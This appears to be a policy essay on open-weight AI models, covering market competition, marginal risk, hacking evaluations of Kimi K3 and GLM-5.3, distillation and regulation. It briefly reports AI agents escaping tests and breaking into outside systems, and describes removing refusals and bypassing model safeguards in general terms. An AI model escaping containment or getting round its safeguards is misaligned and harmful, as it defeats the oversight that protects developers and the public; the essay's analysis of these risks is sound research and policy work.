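Leaving can also be harder than it looks. Developers in Mozilla's survey got open models into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Those who had given up on open models complained mainly about the work of running them, not the cost. A hosting provider can do most of that work, which is another reason competition among hosts matters.

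Being able to switch to an open model protects people least when the closed model is much better. According to Mozilla, Fable 5 beat Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional work such as legal and financial documents. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, that lead means winning about 63% of comparisons. Some firms would hardly notice the difference, but others would pay several times as much for the better model. For those firms, the option of switching seldom limits what the closed model's owner can charge.

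### If developers stop releasing their best models

All of this assumes that somebody keeps publishing good models, but any developer can stop, as Alibaba did with its best Qwen models.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to study why developers give models away. In their economic model, developers choose how open to be, and application makers then choose which AI model to adopt. Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers must therefore expect to recover the rest later, for instance from application makers who adopt the AI model now and become customers of its successors. The estimate depends on how the economic model represents these choices, but it fits what Chinese developers have been doing.

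Whether an investment of this kind is worthwhile depends on how long investors will wait. Suppose a release costs a developer $100 million in lost sales but brings in $45 million of benefits at once and another $80 million after three years. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the later sum is worth 80 / 1.1³, or about $60 million today. The benefits total $105 million, so the developer releases the weights. If investors want 20%, the later sum is worth only $46 million and the total falls to $91 million, so the developer keeps the weights private. The figures are invented, but they show how a developer could stop releasing models without changing its opinion of openness.

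Companies could also stop releasing open weights because the strategy succeeded. Openness helps an unknown company find users, but a company that already has them has less reason to let other hosts sell its model. Some developers are already trying to earn more. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open model. Moonshot also tightened its licence with K3.

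But Mozilla also reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. When one company closes its models, a competitor can win attention by opening its own. If several companies offer open models, customers don't depend on the goodwill of any one of them, though investors may put the same pressure on all of these companies at once.

If releases did stop, existing copies would keep working but would fall behind. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of software task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. After a year without releases, the lag would be 16.4 months:

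2^(16.4 / 5.5) ≈ 7.9

Closed models would then handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open model could. The law firm could still leave its provider, but the closed model's advantage would be worth much more than $4 per contract, so the provider could charge much more before losing the firm.

How much this matters depends on the job. A model that translates menus well today will translate them just as well in 2030. Demirer and colleagues found that for translation and role-play, people use models much weaker than the best available, while programmers want something close to the best. People doing simpler jobs would keep most of their independence for years, but programmers might lose theirs within months.

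A fully open release is less exposed to this, because others with enough chips and money can continue the work. Public funding, which the Swiss model had, makes a project less dependent on investors, though it then depends on a government's budget.

### Evidence that would settle the question

DeepSeek's price increase is a useful test of whether open weights spread control. Other hosts already had the weights for its models and could undercut it. The release had taken away some of DeepSeek's power over price if many customers moved to those hosts, but had mostly given customers a product if they stayed and paid. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's models were still the most popular on OpenRouter in November, but that ranking counts a model's tokens whoever hosts it. Monthly usage figures for each model by host, from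 before and after the increase, would show whether customers moved. OpenRouter has these figures for its own customers.

Researchers could also track the prices of closed models when a strong open model is released. AI prices fall all the time, so researchers would have to compare closed models that the open model matches with closed models that are clearly better than it. If prices fell more for the matched models, that would be good evidence that the option of switching to an open model protects even customers who stay with a closed one.

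The most useful measure of control over training would be the number of organisations that can train a model no more than a few months behind the best without starting from someone else's weights. If that number rises as open-weight models spread, and the newcomers say they learned from earlier releases or earned money by adapting them, then releases are helping to spread control. If only about the same handful of organisations can do this while use multiplies, releases are spreading only use. Researchers would need to separate the effect of published weights from that of published methods.

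Alibaba's retreat offers a way to test whether the supply of open models can survive the loss of a major developer. Qwen now has only 3% of US business spending on open models, while Kimi has 61%. If most of Qwen's former users moved to Kimi within a few months, the supply survived. It would be more worrying if they moved to closed models, or if Moonshot, Kimi's developer, then closed its own models and no other developer replaced it.

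## How much danger released weights add

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. A dangerous model can add little danger if a similar one is already public. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early policy brief that urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a six-step method. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. The analyst then shows what risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left this analysis incomplete.

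They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had good programs for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People could already fake such images with Photoshop, but an open image generator lets someone without any skill make them of a particular person, on a laptop or phone.

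The first answer was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024 but is much less so now.

### Choosing what to compare with

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, so K3 added six steps to what downloadable models could already do. The best American closed models reached step 28.5, so by that comparison K3 added nothing. Web search can't carry out an attack, but a human expert could complete this one in about 20 hours. K3 might therefore save an expert some time and take a novice much further than searching would.

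The comparison with closed models is limited because the testers had turned off those models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal would have to get around the safeguards to use a closed model's full abilities, so the better they work, the more danger an open release adds.

Comparing each release only with the best existing open model has a different problem. Suppose developers may always publish a model that is 5% more capable than the best one already public. After 14 releases, open models would be almost twice as capable:

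1.05^14 ≈ 1.98

No single release would have looked important. OpenAI's researchers raised this problem in their study of marginal risk and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

The best comparison depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish one model should compare it with the models already available, since withholding it won't remove them. A government considering a rule for all future releases should compare a world in which open models keep improving with one in which they don't.

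### Which safeguards survive a release

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Many research teams have shown that people who have the weights can remove these refusals quickly and cheaply.

| Safeguard | What happens to it when the weights are public |
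|---|---|
| Trained refusals | They come with the weights, but users can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | A hosting provider can add its own; someone with a private copy can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account bans | Hosting providers can watch and ban their own customers; nobody watches a private copy |
| Labels marking text or images as AI-made | Users can leave out or remove them |
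| Dangerous material left out of training | The gap in knowledge comes with the weights and is harder to undo |

A lot of people remove refusals from open-weight models. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that had been altered to remove safeguards. Many of the people who download these probably want nothing worse than rude fiction, so the count measures availability more than crime. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. A hospital that trains a model to write discharge letters may make it less cautious without knowing it.

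Some recent open-weight models had weak safeguards to begin with. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a newer model from Zhipu AI, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude, which is sold by Fasano and colleagues' employer, Anthropic. Other techniques may work against Claude, and in June Amazon's researchers used a different one to get around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could respond by training a new filter for everyone who used Fable, but Zhipu AI can't do that for copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines.

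### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release the model. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune it to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

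Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, then trained it further on biology problems and web browsing. They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability threshold.

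The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

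The researchers trained another version for hacking, using 264 puzzles in which the solver has to break into a program, but this barely helped. On professional-level puzzles the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and o3 still did better. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

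OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and the company released it. The study supports part of Hinton's argument, because removing the refusals cost far less than training a model. But it also suggests that fine-tuning can't easily add abilities that a model lacks. If that holds for other models, most of the danger comes from abilities the developer trained into the model before release, which the developer can measure.

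The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and an attacker with better ones might have got better results from the model. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon. A good score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence that a novice could use the model to succeed in a laboratory.

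### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. In the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. People could undo earlier protections within a few hundred steps. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

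Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models, so a determined attacker could get enough computing power to train on more. Finding enough good material would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues also tried combining filtering with other protections, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents.

OpenAI had less success with a milder version of the idea. It roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Perhaps the remaining data was enough to teach the model the same things. If so, a developer who wants filtering to work has to remove nearly all the relevant documents and accept losing some harmless ones.

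Filtering training data should also work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still train a good programming assistant. But the skills needed to find and exploit a software flaw overlap heavily with those needed to fix one, so a model trained without anything useful to hackers would probably be bad at programming.

Modular training, which aims to keep certain knowledge in a separate part of the network, might waste less. A developer could train one model, sell full access to vetted customers and leave the sensitive part out of the public weights. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei named research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but he gave no figures for how well it works. The method would have to pass the test that O'Brien and colleagues set for filtering,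 which is whether an attacker can cheaply teach the public model what the developer left out.

### Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Models have improved so much at hacking since 2025 that OpenAI's reassuring result says little about current releases. In one of its ten attempts, K3 completed the whole 32-step attack, which no open-weight model in OpenAI's study could have come close to doing. If its true success rate is 10%, someone who ran it ten times would have a good chance of at least one success:

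1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Retrying is cheap, since an attempt of the same length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at its developer's prices. However, the simulated network had no defenders watching, and the attacker began with access to it. On a real network, somebody might well notice nine failed attempts before the attacker made a tenth.

K3 was weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it for about 20 of the flaws. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and found it strong on self-contained tasks, including some browser attacks (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

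GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap a few weeks later. Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, succeeded in 56. A difference of six could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 has about a ninth as many weights as K3, so it needs far less memory to run.

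Other evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open-weight models, but not that it had caught up with closed ones. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading closed models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute judged it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). Whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview depends on the test, but its marginal risk over earlier open-weight models is clearly larger than gpt-oss's was.

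### Documented misuse of open-weight models

The title of an October 2026 CBS News explainer, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, is a fair summary of the general worry. Evidence of actual harm varies a lot by type of crime.

The evidence that released weights add danger is strongest for sexual images. Casper says that people who make child sexual abuse images favour open models because these work offline, where nobody can moderate their use. Kapoor and colleagues had already listed several incidents in which people used open models to make sexual images of others without their consent.

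Much of the public evidence on fraud and hacking shows only that criminals could use open models for them. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls, and hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the guardrails (Vicens, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*). They warned that hackers could take over such servers and use them to send spam or write fraudulent messages, but they did not measure how much of this was happening.

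By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. Suppose criminals had carried out five serious attacks with GLM-5.3, and investigators had a 1 in 10 chance of tracing each one to the model. The chance of no public case would be:

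0.9^5 ≈ 59%

### The record of closed models

Some of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks used closed models. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two Anthropic reports, one on criminals who used Claude to direct break-ins and one on an espionage campaign. Monitoring and account bans did not prevent these attacks from starting.

The number of such reports doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones. Anthropic could describe the attacks because it had records of what its customers did. If the same people had used GLM-5.2 on their own machines, no company would have had those records, and perhaps there would have been no report. Saxe expects private use to change cybercrime for this reason. Most criminal groups aren't held up by any single task, but an assistant that nobody monitors could help them with many tasks at once.

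Closed models have also caused harm without a criminal directing them, so keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee safety. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside systems, according to the Wired article *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

The incidents provide very little evidence about whether publishing weights is safe. An open-weight model with the same abilities could also escape from a badly built test, and many more people would be running such tests, some carelessly. The companies could at least shut down their agents and examine the records. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, leave loss of control out of their list of risks for now because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That seems to describe the evidence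 correctly, though Z.ai develops open-weight models and so has an interest in reading it that way.

### Defending against hacking and against disease

To stop a software attack, someone has to find the flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. AI can speed up the first two steps for defenders as much as for attackers. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and offered scans to volunteers who maintain open-source programs.

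Installing the fixes is slower. A hospital may not be able to restart a machine that patients depend on, and some old devices never receive updates. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expects AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and expects the danger to be greatest for systems whose owners haven't installed existing fixes. A fix can also help attackers, who can study what it changed and attack the machines that don't have it yet.

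Wide access still helps defence, because so many people have software to defend. A company with a closed model can vet a few hundred large organisations, but it will miss most of the small businesses and volunteers whose code everyone else relies on. Defenders also know their own systems better than outsiders do and can test them without hiding.

Defence is much slower in biology, even if AI speeds up vaccine design. Amodei points to Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, as evidence that the whole process takes years.

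Few people need a powerful biology model for defence. Vaccine developers and public health laboratory staff are far fewer than software maintainers, and most work for institutions that the model's developer can check. Giving them vetted access to a closed model would preserve most of the defensive benefit. Publishing the weights would mainly add users who have no part in this work, including some who want to cause harm.

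Attackers face physical obstacles in biology too. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models gave people little more help with planning a biological attack than the internet did, and noted that information might not be the main barrier. Models have improved greatly since then, so those results are now weak evidence about current models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern.

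### The best case for each side

People who want to keep the strongest weights private can now cite measurements. Open-weight models failed every simulated network attack in OpenAI's 2025 study, but have since completed one from start to finish. Their safeguards can be removed, attackers can retry cheaply and in private, and no copy can be recalled. In hacking, defenders may eventually gain the advantage but suffer badly while they catch up. In biology, they may never catch up in time, and one successful attack could kill more people than all ordinary misuse. On this view, the lack of a disaster so far is poor evidence of safety, because the models that could cause one are either new or don't exist yet.

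Supporters of release can reply that attackers have plenty of other options. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers working without models such as Mythos can already find many of the flaws those models find. Governments and rich criminal groups can hire experts, and others can trick a closed model or steal access to it. Withholding weights then hurts small defenders most, as Hugging Face found when a closed model refused to help it during an attack. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments focus on securing computer systems. If similar weights will be public within months, a developer that withholds its own gains a little time and gives up real benefits.

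The second argument is quite strong for hacking, where there are many extra defenders and the damage can usually be repaired. It is weak for biology, where better defenses don't help if no one can deploy them in time, and where a few months' delay could matter if it prevented a pandemic. A developer could therefore filter biology data thoroughly but still publish a model that is good at finding software flaws.

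### How much warning the lag gives

Closed models usually gain an ability first, which gives defenders some time before anyone can download a model that has it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag for hacking. The institute gave open and closed models the same 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It then matched each open model to the closed model with about the same score and counted the time between their release dates as the lag.

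GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on these tasks, but in longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, but its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Open-weight models may lag less in hacking than in overall ability.

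UK AISI warned in July that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would soon repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and the two models performed about equally in Anthropic's tests. That lag fits the lower end of the measured range, although Irregular's results suggest a longer one for complicated attacks.

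A few months can make a large difference to how many computers are still exposed. Suppose that each month the owners of a fifth of the remaining vulnerable computers install a fix. The share still vulnerable after m months is:

0.8^m

With a lag of ten months, 11% of the computers are still vulnerable when attackers get the open model. With a lag of seven months, 21% are still vulnerable, and with four months, 41% are. Shortening the lag from ten months to four leaves almost four times as many computers vulnerable, even though defenders work just as fast.

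The warning also has to reach people. This worked fairly well with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic announced what the model could do and gave defenders access. If a company kept such a model secret, or released it with safeguards that criminals could easily bypass, defenders would have less time than the measured lag.

UK AISI measured the lag only for hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. Even ten months would be too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine against an unknown virus, but it would give an open-weight developer time to learn from closed models which biological knowledge had become dangerous and to filter it out before training the next model.

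## Whether governments can keep weights closed

A government can order companies on its territory to keep their strongest models' weights private, as Hinton wants. People there could still get such a model if a foreign developer published one, someone stole a closed model, or a competitor trained an imitation on a closed model's answers.

### Foreign releases and stolen weights

Foreign releases are the easiest of these routes, since most of the popular open-weight developers are Chinese and American law doesn't bind them. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) pointed out that if the United States had banned Kimi K3, people in other countries could still have downloaded it. An American criminal could have got a copy from a foreign website.

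Theft is harder, partly because the files are so large. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and each byte is eight bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying them would take:

1.56 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁹ ≈ 12,500 seconds, or about 3.5 hours

If the owner limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copying takes two weeks and somebody may notice. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) reported that closed developers were putting "vast resources" into preventing theft.

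Such limits don't prevent leaks by people who are allowed to have the file. Meta's first LLaMA leaked after the company shared it with researchers. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

A government that stole Fable 5's weights may also have good reason not to publish them, since it could use them for espionage and would lose its advantage by sharing them. Such a theft would alter the balance of power between countries but wouldn't help Hinton's lone attacker unless the stolen copy leaked.

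### How distillation copies behaviour

Distillation works without access to the weights. Suppose a company sells conversions from miles to kilometres but keeps its program's single weight, 1.6, secret. A competitor asks the company to convert 2 miles and 5 miles and receives 3.2 and 8. When the competitor trains its own program on those pairs, that program's weight also settles at 1.6.

With a language model, the competitor sends the closed model many prompts, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to predict them token by token. The new model has its own design and behaves like the original on the kinds of questions the competitor asked, but perhaps quite differently on others. The competitor doesn't recover the original weights, because many different sets of weights can produce similar answers.

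In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence.

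The average is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. This helps explain why Kyle Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, considers distillation hard to police, because companies struggle to tell it apart from legitimate use.

If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens. The K2 Team used more than 2,000 times as many to pre-train its model. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, but it could provide useful examples for post-training, where a fairly small amount of good data can change a model's behaviour a lot.

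The later accusation about K3 has a similar limit. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reported a White House official's claim that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Because of the export order in June, the public could use Fable for only about 18 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. Moonshot could have collected millions of answers in that time, but it had almost certainly begun pre-training K3 earlier. Even if the accusation is true, Fable probably affected only the last stages of K3's training.

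Kyle Chan thinks distillation alone can't explain how close K3 came to the best American models, and gives much of the credit to Chinese talent and investment. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei said distillation helps China "partially evade chip bans" and can bring its best models within a few months of American ones. These views are compatible, since a skilled team can save computing power by learning from somebody else's model.

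Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions against laboratories accused of distillation. Sanctions might deter future distillation, but they can't remove weights that a laboratory has already published. A closed developer could check every customer's identity and restrict suspicious requests, which would also give it more power over honest customers. But as long as it sells answers to the public, some of those answers can end up in a competitor's training data.

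Filters limit what a competitor can copy. When someone asked Fable about most biology topics, a weaker model answered, so a competitor would have learned little about Fable's abilities in biology. Distillation is therefore more likely to spread general skills, such as programming, than knowledge that filters block.

### What each measure can reach

| Measure | Whom it binds | Whom it misses | When it works |
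|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Companies in the country | Criminals and people abroad | After release |
| Ban on downloads | Websites and internet companies under the country's law | People who already have copies or use foreign sites | After release |
| Duties on hosting providers | Companies that sell access to the model | People running private copies, and foreign providers | After release |
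| Procurement rules | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else | After release |
| Chip controls | Makers and sellers of chips, and companies that rent them out | Smugglers and developers with other chips | Before training |
| Release licences | Developers under the country's law | Foreign developers and thieves | Before release |
| International agreement | Developers in countries that sign | Developers elsewhere | Before release, if countries enforce it |

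The officials who wanted to restrict Chinese models in July were mainly considering limits on business use. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they feared China could use the models for surveillance and that cheap models could threaten American AI companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the idea of a Chinese "backdoor" a misconception, because companies can download the models and add their own safeguards. He is right that a model running on a company's own servers need not send anything to China, but a developer could still have trained harmful behaviour into the weights, and testers often fail to find it.

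A ban would have been expensive for the companies that obeyed it. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, and Fable 5 cost $50. A startup generating a billion output tokens a month would pay $15,000 for K3 and $50,000 for Fable 5. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued that Britain should not copy such a ban, because it would fall hardest on firms that can't afford the large American companies' prices.

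Blocking downloads would inconvenience researchers more than criminals, who can use torrents or foreign sites. Duties on hosting providers are more promising for models as large as K3, because few people can run them without renting hardware. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends focusing more on firms that provide access to models.

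A government could require hosting providers to identify customers, keep records and cut off anyone who uses a model for attacks. This would work less well for smaller models such as GLM-5.3, and hardly at all for one that fits on a laptop.

Extending identity checks to downloads would be a much bigger change. An article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about domestic misuse.

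Procurement rules have a narrower purpose. In January 2025, for example, Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices. Such rules may protect official data, and large government contracts can influence which models suppliers choose, but they do nothing to stop attackers.

### Controlling chips instead of models

Chip controls can prevent a foreign developer from training a strong model. Amodei considers them the most direct way to stop China from overtaking the United States. In Anthropic's statement, he argues that China can't make enough chips to build stronger models than American companies do, and that slowing Chinese training would also reduce the risk of misuse.

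Developers have found ways around the controls. Amodei complains of "rampant smuggling", and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaking export rules by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. When *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* appeared in late July, neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the accusation. Chinese chips are also improving. Kyle Chan notes that several recent Chinese models are larger than many outsiders thought could be trained on Chinese hardware.

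A developer can also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet, so the chips never enter China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such remote access, according to CNAS. The rule applies to the supply of computing power, so it could slow future releases but would not affect K3.

Chip controls affect both open and closed models. A Chinese government short of chips could reserve them for secret military models and leave companies fewer for models they meant to publish. But scarcity may also encourage companies to publish weights, because foreign hosting providers can then use their own chips to serve foreign customers. If that happens, controls would make the best Chinese models weaker but a larger share of them open.

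### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act has lighter rules for general-purpose models released under a "free and open-source licence". To qualify, a developer must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and usage. The developer does not have to publish the training code or data.

The exemption therefore depends on weights, although its name suggests code. A developer who publishes all its training code but keeps the weights private gets no exemption. Publishing the weights under the Apache licence with the required information can be enough to qualify, even if nobody could rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative would not call that release open source.

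Developers who qualify don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A regulator can see from the summary which broad sources went into the model, but under the EU version of openness an outsider could not search the data for a particular book.

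The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Anthropic's framework uses the same threshold. Olmo 3 falls well below it, and K3 probably exceeds it.

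K3 would probably not have qualified anyway, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Moonshot's licence requires one from large companies that sell access to models.

The EU's AI Act does not ban developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models with fines, and can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or "recall" a model. Such an order could end access to a closed model in the EU. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its own download page, but other people would keep their copies.

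Developers may also try to avoid the EU. Meta excluded people and companies based there from the licence for some Llama models that can process images. European companies that followed the licence could not use those models, but anyone willing to ignore it could still download the weights.

### US federal and state law

As of early December 2026, US federal law does not require developers to get a general licence before publishing weights. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, it excluded published weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a single foreign customer, but could have published them without one. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

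The exception was consistent with US export controls, which generally don't apply to published information. Restrictions on publication can also violate the right to free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read ideas in weights the way they can in source code, so a court might give weights less protection. A law that restricted weights but not code or research papers would also be closer to Hinton's argument.

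The federal government has done little about open releases since July. Its August testing scheme leaves them out, and the disclosure rule it was considering in November would apply to companies that use Chinese models, not to developers who publish weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the industry was right to oppose a ban, but that requirements to reduce risk should still apply to open models.

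California came closer to restricting releases in 2024. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* describes the state's Senate Bill 1047 as a proposal that would have limited the distribution of open models. The original bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, which is impossible once other people have copies. Legislators narrowed this requirement to models still under the developer's control, and the governor then vetoed the bill.

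A milder law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft. A developer can comply with this law and still publish its weights, and the provision on theft then no longer applies to them.

California's AI Transparency Act conflicts more directly with open licences. As enacted in 2024, it requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put hidden labels in what their systems produce. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed the labelling feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. An Apache licence is irrevocable, so a provider that used one couldn't meet this requirement.

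From January 2027, a 2025 amendment bars websites where people can download a generator's "source code or model weights" from knowingly offering generators that do not add the required labels to their output. The amendment covers both code and weights, but someone who wants to make unlabelled fake photographs needs the weights, because the code alone is not a working generator. The amendment could lead a site such as Hugging Face to remove a model.

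### China's draft export controls

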